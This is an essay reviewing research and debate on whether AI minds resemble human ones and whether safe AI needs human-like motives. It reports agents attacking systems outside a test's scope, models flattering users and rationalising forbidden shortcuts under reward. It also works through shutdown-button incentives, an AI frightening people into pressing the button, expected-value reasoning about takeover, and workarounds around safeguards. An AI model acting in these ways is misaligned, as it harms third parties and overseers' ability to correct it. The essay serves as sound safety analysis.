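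AI systems can learn differently from animals and still end up similar to them. The vision models that Mahner and colleagues studied learned in many different ways, none of them the way an animal does, yet came to share features with monkeys and people. But Pachocki claims only that we can't take likeness for granted, and the evidence supports this. Linsley's networks labelled photographs as accurately as people did while relying on different parts of the images. Two systems that differ in this way agree on familiar pictures but may disagree on unusual ones, such as a cow on a beach.

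Pachocki's own example is less clearly alien. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions outside the scope of the test and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. This was a serious failure to apply a principle to a new situation, but people do similar things, as when a burglar refuses to lie to a guard but still climbs in through the window. Although the incident shows that the training did not generalise as OpenAI wanted, it does not show that it generalised in a way no human would.

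The third step concerns the assistant's character. Pachocki describes two common ways of training a model to behave well. Developers can reward it for following a written set of principles, which often works but depends on covering enough situations. Or they can steer it towards the well-behaved characters in its pretraining data, as the persona selection model suggests. He thinks a character produced by the second method may not survive further training. If developers train a well-intentioned model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to twist its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

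This could happen the same way the odd method took over in the earlier example. Suppose a model stops at a forbidden shortcut in most attempts, but occasionally produces an excuse for using it and succeeds. If the reward depends only on success, training will strengthen the excuse along with the shortcut. The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on developers failing to notice and penalise the shortcut. The persona could also lose its honesty this way and still resemble a person, since people are very good at finding reasons why a rule does not apply to them.

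There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems become less human-like as they grow more capable. Pachocki says that recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model were "likely" an example of this change, but he gives no measurements. Marks and colleagues, who work at a rival company, did not notice their account becoming less reliable in 2025. Pachocki also says that Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so by OpenAI's own assessment, its models' character has not steadily worsened as they became more capable.

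The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulation with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside the scope of its task. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Astra is also a far more capable hacker, and a model can only complete an attack that it has the skill for, so the difference may reflect ability as much as willingness.

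## Can people understand a mind built unlike their own?

The first AI to match people at nearly every task will either work internally much as we do or not, and both possibilities cause trouble. If it works as we do, developers can probably scale it up very fast. If it doesn't, we can't understand it by comparing it with ourselves, so it will be harder to make sure it is trying to do what we want. Working as we do means sharing the mostly unknown habits of thought that make people capable. Whether a machine seems angry wouldn't tell us if it shares them. Real systems may also work only partly as we do.

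The case for fast scaling starts with the limits of a human life. People get new ideas partly by combining old ones. Someone with 1,000 ideas has 499,500 pairs to try, and someone with ten times as many ideas has about a hundred times as many pairs. Developers could copy a brilliant mathematician's best habits of thought into ten thousand other minds. A mind that did not age could also learn from experience which lines of research produce results over a century. But most pairs of ideas are worthless, and hardware could slow all this down considerably. Ten thousand emulated people would need 200 million H100 chips, by the LessWrong memo's estimate.

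### Understanding by resemblance

If a colleague is opening kitchen cupboards with a kettle boiling behind her, you can guess that she wants a cup, and that she will wash a dirty one if she finds no clean ones. You can use your own mind as a model of hers because your concept of a cup connects to much the same ideas as hers does, such as drinking, washing-up and other people's property. An AI might have a concept that responds to cups but connects to different things. Even if we knew it was "thinking about a cup", we could then predict little about what it would do next.

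If an AI's concepts don't match ours, we have to judge it by its past behaviour, which can mislead us. The game-playing AI in Langosco's study seemed to be seeking a coin until the researchers moved it. A very capable mind would meet many new situations, including some it created by learning new skills or settling conflicts among its habits.

We can predict what an AI will do from its past behaviour if its circumstances never change much. If they do change, we may still be able to predict it if we think the same way, because we can work out where that thinking leads in the new situation. Otherwise we would have to study the AI's workings directly, and people have made slow progress even in explaining how their own minds work.

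The dilemma could be wrong in several ways. Some mind might work very differently from ours and still be easy to understand. Some rules also constrain behaviour regardless of the kind of mind behind it. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it, and traders who want repeat business have to keep their bargains. But it is hard to say how we could rely on such a rule in a mind that keeps changing and that we don't understand. We might also build something useful and safe that nobody understands well, but whether safety requires understanding is a separate dispute.

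People can also overestimate how much other minds resemble their own. Few researchers would assume that every possible mind feels fear, but they might more readily assume that every mind plans as humans do, by sketching a promising outline and then filling in the details. The assumption about planning is safer, since such abstract features may be useful to many kinds of mind, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from humans.

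### Distinctions without a description

Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that a network could draw distinctions nobody can describe. A property is any way of dividing a network's possible internal states into two groups, such as those that represent Paris and those that don't. A description is a finite string of symbols, whether words, mathematics or computer code.

All finite strings can go into one endless list, as Yampolskiy's minds can. But if there are infinitely many possible states, as there would be if activations could take any value on a continuous scale, their properties can't all be listed this way. Given any list of properties, we can pick a different state for each entry and define a new property that disagrees with each entry about the state picked for it. The new property differs from every entry, so the list is incomplete. There are therefore more properties than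 descriptions, and some properties have no description.

Real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only finitely many states and the strict result does not apply. Pierucci and colleagues accept this and consider how long the descriptions would be. N states have 2^N properties, so describing a typical one takes about N yes-or-no answers. A hundred on-off switches have about 10³⁰ states, so a typical property of them has a description in principle, but it would take about 10³⁰ answers, too many for anyone to write down.

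The argument has the same weakness as counting possible minds. A railway signal box with a hundred levers has just as many properties, and nearly all of them are arbitrary groupings of lever positions that make no difference to the trains. Pierucci and colleagues say that most properties of a network's states are like this, and that whether a trained model uses any indescribable ones is an empirical question. Any distinction a network draws has a finite description, because its weights specify how to draw it. But a person can understand the distinction only if it also has a description that is short enough and in familiar enough terms.

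A neural network might represent ideas that we have no word for. We can name ambivalence and indifference between love and hate, but we have no word for the midpoint between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about what mathematical systems can prove about themselves. Both ideas may be points in the same space in a network, which would give them a midpoint, but it would be interesting only if the network did something consistent with it. A more plausible example of an unnamed idea is a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that avoids the expected chord, a legal exception and a late step that changes a program's result. "Broken expectation" roughly covers all four, but the feature might represent something more exact.

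Training AIs to cooperate with one another could encourage such concepts. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents learned to communicate in human language, then trained on a task that rewarded only success. Their language drifted from ordinary usage but remained useful to them. A message only has to affect the receiving agent in the right way, so nothing keeps it readable to people unless developers also reward clarity. But an odd message may still have an ordinary meaning, as with the strange words in models' reasoning.

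### Finding something before naming it

Pierucci and colleagues want to study networks the way Wilhelm Röntgen studied X-rays. He gave them that name because he did not know what they were, but he could still produce them, block them with lead and photograph the bones in a hand. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation, specifying which internal structure is under study, from interpretation, expressing what that structure represents in human concepts. Researchers could designate a structure without interpreting it.

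Most current methods for interpreting neural networks start with a human concept. To find where a network represents truth, for example, researchers give it true and false sentences and compare its activity on the two. This approach is unlikely to find a concept that no person has. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting with any pattern that recurs in the network's activity and asking later what it means. To count as a candidate xeno-representation, the pattern must reappear reliably across a defined set of contexts, changing it must have a consistent effect, and attempts to label it must give poor or conflicting results.

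The second requirement can be written as:

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Z is the internal pattern, z is its normal value in this context, and δ is a change the researchers make to it. Y is something they can measure afterwards, such as how often the model refuses a request. "Do" means they set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. The formula requires that changing the pattern alters the probabilities of different outcomes.

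The outcome can be as odd as whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter a, provided the researchers define it exactly. They should also make random changes of the same size for comparison, because a large enough disturbance to any part of a network will change its output. They should choose the pattern and the outcome using one set of data and test them on another, because a search through thousands of patterns will turn up some striking coincidences.

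To weigh the results, they can calculate a Bayes factor:

BF = P(D | H₁) ÷ P(D | H₀)

D is the data, H₁ is the hypothesis that changing this particular pattern has its own effect, and H₀ is the hypothesis that general disturbance and differences in context fully explain the data. If the data are 20 times as probable under H₁ as under H₀, the factor is 20, which favours H₁. The researchers could also map how the pattern relates to others, such as which known concepts it lies closest to.

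This is a sensible programme, but so far it is only a proposal, and the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues describe in detail are hypothetical. The labelling requirement is the weakest part. A pattern may resist labelling because no human concept fits it, or because nobody has yet thought of the right one. X-rays, for example, turned out to be light with a very short wavelength, which physicists already had the ideas to understand. A human concept could likewise turn out to fit a candidate xeno-representation, and no experiment could rule this out.

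A pattern of activity inside a model could be useful for safety even if no one had a name for it. If the pattern reliably appeared before the model broke its rules, developers could treat it as an alarm. They would know more than if they had watched only the model's behaviour, but they would be assuming that the pattern meant the same thing in new circumstances. They could not confirm this by reading the model's explanations, since developers report that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing.

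### Would different minds find the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the main reason to think we will understand an AI's concepts. It holds that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts because the world favours them. The reasoning is that most details of a system don't matter at a distance. Air in a room contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone deciding whether to wear a coat needs only the temperature. Any mind that has to predict things without tracking every molecule would find the same summary useful. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) set out a project to test the idea.

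Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one mind can be sure that another has information equivalent to its concept. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, and Bob's may be quite different from Alice's. Alice's variable, Λ (the Greek letter lambda), is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

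- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0. H measures the uncertainty that remains, so either part is enough by itself to work out Λ.

Their examples show how the conditions differ.

| Hidden variable | Parts observed | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a die is weighted | Separate rolls | Yes | No, since one roll reveals little |
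| Colour of a bicycle | Small patches of a photograph | Not if the patches also share, say, the lighting | Yes |
| Temperature of a gas that has settled down | Well-separated regions of the gas | Yes | Yes |

If Alice's variable meets both conditions, it can always be worked out from Bob's. Bob's variable explains the whole connection between the two parts, so it must contain any information they share. That includes Alice's variable, which can be read from either part. No other kind of variable has this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, and Alice's would have to be readable from whichever he chose. The result also holds approximately when the conditions are nearly met, which matters because real concepts are seldom exact.

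If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the theorem guarantees that her natural concepts are present somewhere in Bob's model, but Bob's concepts may contain a great deal that can't be worked out from hers. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find her concepts in a network with billions of weights. It also assumes that the two agree about the observations in question, whereas a superintelligence would predict many things better than we do. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that a natural latent doesn't always exist. One seems more likely to exist for temperature than for fairness.

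There is evidence that different minds often share concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. They couldn't do this if they had to consider every way of dividing up the world, so they must already have a short list of likely meanings. Neural networks contain many features that people recognise, and separately trained networks partly converge on similar representations. But networks trained on human writing and photographs could have picked up our concepts from us, so these findings are weaker evidence about minds that learn in other ways.

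Although humans invented chess, it provides a better test because AlphaZero taught itself to play without copying anyone's understanding of the game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero had developed many close counterparts to human chess concepts.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results from another network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could recover human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from the network's early layers, but with only 50–65% accuracy from its deeper layers. They describe the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations". They may be right, or the network may use the familiar concepts early on and then no longer need to keep them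 in a readable form while it chooses a move.

A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* distinguished useful abstractions from unique ones. Our concepts may be useful to any mind without being the only ones that work, just as rival scientific schools can each make progress on the same phenomenon. An AI will think in our terms if our concepts are unique, but if they are only useful, we may find them in the AI among many others that we don't recognise.

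### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People may be able to learn concepts they don't yet have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested this by extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger side should score about 61%. Whatever separated them was presumably something the program had learned late in its training. For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for the simplest direction in the network's activity that told them apart:

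find the smallest v such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here, z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line, z⁻ is its activity along a worse one, and v is the candidate concept, whose meaning nobody had to specify in advance. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, which measures how strongly the concept is present. "Smallest" means that the sizes of v's entries have the lowest possible total, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

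Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, then checked whether it did better on new examples. The earlier version had to be one that chose the same move as the later version less than 20% of the time, and that condition eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

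Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

All four improved. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 afterwards. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

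In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that chess teachers normally warn against, and have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same trade would have lost the game. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but using it to prepare a slow queen sacrifice was new to the grandmaster.

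Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because four players is a very small sample. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The researchers think top players are less prone to this because they already look for strange moves. A comparison group shown unrelated AlphaZero moves would have helped test these explanations. The researchers made such a comparison only with their AI student, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

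The experiment shows that a machine can have useful ideas that experts lack and can probably learn. It provides little evidence about ideas that nobody could learn, because the researchers selected concepts that could be taught to an AI. They also had trouble putting the concepts into words, and suggest that an entirely new one may need a new term. The grandmasters worked from examples, so there seems to be a useful level of understanding between locating a concept and being able to define it. But chess has fixed rules, and AlphaZero could provide an answer for every puzzle. It would be much harder to check our understanding of a superintelligence's plan for an economy.

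### What could ants ask of us?

People also need concepts to tell an AI what they want. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer supposes that a superintelligence is as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, and that it will reliably do what we specify. To explore what we could specify, he writes seven short fictional memoirs by humans who serve ants.

In the first scenario, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, both services an ant could want. When disease strikes, they don't know what to do, because no ant could have asked them to study medicine. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies so there are always more to kill. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards.

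Restricting what the humans may do prevents the farms, but it also prevents most of the help they could give the ants. If they may do research in their spare time but must stick to their old tasks, they identify the deadly fungus but let the colonies collapse. If they may only answer questions, they can tell the ants where a predator is but can't explain infection. If they may act on their own knowledge, but only in ways an ant would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal.

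In the sixth memoir, the humans may do anything except alter the ant hill and its surroundings. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect one species on Earth, but the ants never get the chance to live elsewhere because that would mean changing the hill. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. It decides that some would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. An ant with an opinion about this would hardly be an ant any more, so the council's question may have no right answer.

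The analogy makes our position look somewhat worse than it is, because results are often easier to describe than methods. A villager in 1348 could have asked for an end to the plague without knowing about bacteria. He would have welcomed antibiotics, even though he could not have imagined them, because he knew what it meant to be alive and well. Our concepts are more likely to fail when the result itself is unfamiliar, as with the ants and their altered hill. The villager would have needed some lessons before he could say whether parents should choose embryos by their genetic scores, but unlike an ant, he could have understood those lessons.

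Conitzer considers a similar reply, that language, culture and help from AI may let human understanding keep growing. He finds it fairly plausible but doubts anyone can be confident that nothing important lies permanently beyond us. His example is quantum physics, which people still can't grasp intuitively after a century. Engineers still use it to design computer chips, so we can use a theory without understanding it intuitively.

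He also suspects that many safety researchers have a weaker AI in mind, such as one that is far better than us at engineering but has gaps in its general understanding. Our concepts might be good enough to instruct such a system. With a true superintelligence, he thinks a lot depends on whether moral facts exist. If they do, it might discover them and need less guidance from us, though we may not like what it finds. He imagines it concluding that humanity should gradually give way to a society of lizards. If there are no moral facts, more depends on our instructions, which would have to cover options we can't conceive of.

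Conitzer suggests that the problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that solving it really well would require solving every other problem in philosophy too. He borrows the term from computer science, where researchers often find good approximate answers to problems they don't expect to solve exactly in a reasonable time. He thinks long reflection, perhaps with help from advanced but not yet superhuman AI, might produce a good approximate answer here too, if nobody rushes to build a superintelligence first.

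## Does an AI need human-like motives to be safe?

People may never fully understand a superintelligence, but they could still live safely alongside one that wanted good things for them, or one that reliably refused to harm them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods will produce neither. That November, Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, restated their central argument and replied to it. In his version, the argument goes like this:

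1. Current methods produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, which happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What an AI with such drives wants most is a world that contains almost nothing people value.
3. A superintelligence with these drives could take over the world and remake it to suit them.
4. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods, it will leave a world that is worth almost nothing to us.

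An AI could cause people's deaths without disliking them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own purposes, people tend to die as a side effect.

Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it is made of human concepts, even if no human has that motive. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have a human-like motive if it meant by "paperclip" what we mean. He calls a drive strange if it doesn't quite match any human concept. Such a drive might produce the same behavior as honesty in every test but different behavior in other situations.

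### Squirrels, sugar and training

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise by comparing training with natural selection. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online resources, begins with squirrels. Those that felt an urge to hide nuts survived more winters, so the urge spread. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, but it would have to understand winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them had a brain that could do this, so natural selection gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts rather than a desire for descendants.

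Sweetness used to be a good sign that food was nourishing, and evolution could make us like sugar more easily than it could make us care about nutrition. Now that we can manufacture food, some of the tastiest things we can eat are bad for us. In an early essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that wanted only what evolution selected for. They would eat because they had worked out that food helps them reproduce, and they would give up sweets as soon as sweets made reproducing harder.

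It is also hard to predict such tastes from outside. Yudkowsky suggests that an alien who knew which nutrients our ancestors needed would expect us to crave bear fat with honey and salt flakes, rather than ice cream. (Somebody has since tried the bear fat, and reported on it in *And it was surprisingly good*.)

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that training strengthens whatever inner mechanism most easily improves the behaviour. Developers who reward a model for answers that users like may want it to help people, but the ratings fit "help the user" and "make the user press thumbs-up" equally well. Recent models have flattered people, even some at risk of psychosis, and Yudkowsky and Soares see this flattery as a drive like the squirrel's.

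*Human Values Are Contingent* argues that human kindness arose in a way that training can't easily repeat. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and each could use his own brain as a rough model of other people's. We don't keep this modelling entirely separate from our own feelings, so we wince when somebody drops a rock on his toe. A neural network has no body and doesn't start with a brain like ours, so it has to learn about our pain as a fact about something unlike itself. It could learn this without reacting in any way like a wince.

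Pope challenges the comparison in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* by pointing out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not attach a reward to it. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness in pretraining, before developers start to reward it for either. This is a serious objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares explain the squirrel's blind urge by its lack of understanding. But the ratings are still ambiguous, so a model that understands both helping and pleasing could still end up wanting to please rather than help.

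According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, training a model for a particular task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. A breeder who notices that a dog bites can stop breeding from it. In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith said that nothing in evolution tested creatures for unwanted motives. Testing early humans in enough different situations would have shown that they would use contraception, since they weren't hiding their motives. Developers can run tests like these, though the tests will stop working if an AI begins to hide its motives.

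### When a small error costs everything

Carlsmith sees the book's argument as a version of an older one about the fragility of value. On this view, an AI with slightly wrong values will produce a nearly worthless world if it pursues them hard enough. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Stuart Russell's explanation that when a system maximises a score that depends on only some of the things it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values, and we may care about one of those.

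Suppose an AI divides 100 units of land between factories and farms. People need both, so we can measure their welfare by multiplying the two amounts, but the AI's score counts only factories.

| Factories | Farms | AI's score | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the AI started with 20 factories and could convert only a little land, it would seem to share our values, because its score and our welfare would rise together. With full control, it would leave no farms. Adding the farms to its score at a tenth of the weight would not save them, because each unit of land converted to factories would still raise the score by 0.9. The farms might survive if they counted toward the score and each extra factory added less to it than the one before.

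Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would constantly reach such extremes. Today's AIs only occasionally meet situations radically unlike their training, but a superintelligence would have options nobody has had before and could invent more. Good behaviour in ordinary cases therefore doesn't reassure them. Yudkowsky has said that their book doesn't rely much on the old idea of a near miss, because he thinks current methods are too crude to get that close. He expects an AI's values to look roughly right in training but lead to very different results outside it.

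Carlsmith is not sure that value is so fragile. The same reasoning seems to predict that two people with slightly different values, or one person at two ages, would each create a world the other found worthless. Either that prediction is wrong, or we should worry about powerful people for the same reason. Some values also seem less fragile than others. An AI that mainly wanted to prevent suffering might not need a perfect list of everything good, and an AI that cared at least a little about what other people want might leave room for it. However, he accepts for the sake of argument that long-term goals pursued extremely hard must be almost exactly right, and that current methods probably won't achieve this.

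### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Yudkowsky distinguishes two aims for developers. A sovereign AI is one that people trust to pursue its own goals without correction. A corrigible AI accepts instruction, correction and shutdown even if its own motives are imperfect. Carlsmith agrees that nobody can build a trustworthy sovereign with current methods, but he doesn't think anybody should be trying to. He argues that even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, and people would lose control of their future, however well it turned out. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions safely and help people with the later steps, including making the next generation of AIs safe.

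Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer corrigible AI as a near-term aim, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI with strange drives can be corrigible.

Carlsmith (who had joined Anthropic by the time of his talk but was speaking for himself) describes a kind of corrigible AI that is not perfectly obedient. Like a conscientious objector, it would refuse to take part in something terrible, but it would not resist when its developers retrained it or shut it down. People do resist both death and brainwashing, yet hardly any of them are planning to kill everyone.

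In Carlsmith's framework, whether an AI goes rogue depends on how much it wants the power it could gain, how content it is with the best well-behaved option, how much it objects to the actions required, and how much it fears failure. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover 10 points above behaving well, and a failed attempt 2 points below. With a 5% chance of success, trying is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 2 = −1.4 points, so it has no reason to try. With a 90% chance, trying is worth 8.8 points, and the AI would try unless its objection to the actions themselves outweighed that gain.

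Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many preferences will be impossible to satisfy fully, so the AI will always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, but not necessarily enough, because a slight preference is sufficient only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI. He is therefore most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict. An AI might also have only one strange drive, such as a desire for high marks. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could give such an AI high marks for as long as nobody catches it behaving dangerously.

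Companies may also make AIs ambitious on purpose, which Carlsmith takes more seriously. Customers will want AIs that can run a business for years, and an AI with a ten-year goal has reasons to avoid being switched off. He answers that ten years is much less than the whole future, and that the AI might pursue the goal only because someone told it to. He compares such an AI to a virtuous person who works hard to save children because virtue requires it. The AI should stop when its instructions change. One reader of his essay doubted this, because an AI trained to finish tasks could easily treat an order to stop as one more obstacle.

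### Recognising a cat, and making the perfect one

Carlsmith's main reply is that an AI can refuse harmful actions without sharing our ultimate aims. Someone with a firm rule against lying asks whether what he is about to say is a lie, and if it is, he doesn't say it. He will refuse to lie today even if this means he will tell five lies next week, because he isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even his own. Carlsmith wants an AI to follow its instructions in the same way, even when they lead to a shutdown that stops it from following any more.

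This requires the AI to sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Carlsmith thinks it can do so adequately with concepts that are slightly off, and he gives the example of image classifiers. Adding faint static to a picture of a gorilla may cause a classifier to label it a school bus. No person would make that mistake, so classifiers evidently don't see as we do. They are still reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike those in their training. Choosing an action that fits someone's instructions may be much like choosing a picture that contains a cat.

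Making the most cat-like picture possible would be a harder test. The maker would have to take its idea of a cat to an extreme, where a small mistake in the idea could produce something bizarre. Carlsmith thinks a sovereign AI would have to take its values to an extreme in the same way, while a corrigible one would use its rules more like a filter. An honest person uses honesty as a filter when he checks that what he says is honest enough, rather than searching for the most honest thing he could say.

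Carlsmith calls a slightly wrong idea of honesty "schmonesty". An AI devoted to schmonesty would behave honestly in training and differ from us in some unusual cases. But two honest people would also disagree about some unusual cases, and we wouldn't conclude from this that either is dangerous. To show that schmonesty is fatal, someone would have to show that it fails in situations the AI will actually meet, and that the failure leads the AI to seize power instead of just doing something odd. Carlsmith finds no such argument in the book. He says there is a well-known argument that value is fragile, but that nobody has made a comparable argument about corrigibility.

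The comparison with classifiers supports Carlsmith's argument less once an AI has to plan. Linsley and colleagues found that accurate vision models can rely heavily on the background of a picture. This does little harm as long as the pictures come from ordinary life. But an audience member at Carlsmith's talk pointed out that a planner deliberately searches through unusual options. Suppose an AI's rule against harm misses one harmful plan in a million. If the AI considers ten harmful plans, the chance that one gets past the rule is about 1 in 100,000. If it considers ten million, about ten will get past, and if they achieve the goal better than the harmless plans do, the AI will choose one of them. Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a good reason for fear, but he thought it was less clear that an AI would direct such a search against its own rules.

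### The nearest plan the rules do not forbid

Researchers call this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbour". If we forbid an AI to lie, it may look for a way to take over without saying anything false, and if we forbid that too, it may find another method. Before Carlsmith's essay, Yudkowsky and Soares argued that this makes corrigibility "anti-natural". A capable AI is useful because it finds clever ways round obstacles, and a safeguard that makes its task harder is also an obstacle. They doubt that developers can encourage this kind of thinking in general but switch it off for safeguards. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces the relevant parts of their online resources.

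*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) named this problem, which appears even in a very simple model. In the version in the online resources, an AI has two ways of scoring outcomes, U₁ and U₂, and a button that should switch it from U₁ to U₂. U₁ might reward following the user's instructions, and U₂ might reward shutting down cleanly. An AI that cares only about U₁ will try to stop anyone from pressing the button, because after the switch it would no longer work towards U₁.

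A programmer might try to fix this with a combined score:

V = U₁ if nobody has pressed the button, and U₂ if somebody has

The AI now has no reason to delete the button, but it cares whether someone presses it. If it expects 10 points from carrying on and 6 from shutting down, it will try to keep people away from the button. The programmer could rescale U₂ so that shutting down is also worth 10. The AI is then indifferent, but if a setback later cuts the value of carrying on to 7, it can gain 3 points by frightening somebody into pressing the button.

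Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), held workshops on the problem, and none of the mathematicians who came found a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that people have put much less effort into it than into string theory, for example. Carlsmith joked that he wasn't going to treat MIRI's failure at a workshop as important evidence.

Carlsmith's more substantial reply is that MIRI was trying to fit corrigibility into the wrong kind of agent. The agents it modelled maximise one fixed score over time, whereas someone who refuses to lie judges only the action in front of him. Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will behave like maximisers, because others can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the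 drink he started with. Carlsmith answers that a person who refuses to lie can have perfectly consistent preferences at any one moment. Even if the rule leaves him worse off over time, the loss may be small. People who want to succeed usually gain more from charm and energy than from making sure nobody can exploit them in this way.

This answers the mathematical argument well, but he accepts that it doesn't solve the practical problem. An AI that must obey the law will find it harder to make money than one that can break it unnoticed. Developers must also get the strength of each rule right. If a rule against lying is too weak, the AI will ignore it when enough is at stake. If the rule is absolute, the AI may focus so much on avoiding the tiny chance that something it says could count as a lie that it stops being useful. The rules also have to prevent it from building a second AI that lies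 for it.

Another proposal is to remove the competing goals. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the researcher Max Harms recommends training an AI to have corrigibility as its only objective, without separate moral values, because any other goal can give it a reason to resist shutdown. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay suggested something similar, adding that an AI which roughly wanted to keep people in control might also want to correct its own mistakes about what this means. The plan avoids a conflict between goals and rules, but if the AI tried to maximise people's control over it, a small mistake about control could matter as much as a small mistake about cats in the search for the perfect cat.

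Even thoroughly human motives would not solve the problem of plans that an AI's principles fail to block. Carlsmith points out that if there are enough easy ways to take over, an AI with the best human ideals could presumably find one that broke none of its principles. A human version of honesty can have gaps too, though they are easier to predict than the gaps in an alien version.

### What good behaviour has shown so far

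Carlsmith finds the behaviour of existing models somewhat reassuring. In 2023, Sydney, an erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, alarmed many people. He argues that if they counted Sydney as evidence that alignment is hard, they should count the rarity of similar cases since then as evidence that it is easier than they thought. He thinks the first AIs able to do useful safety research could help a great deal if they follow instructions about as reliably as current chatbots do.

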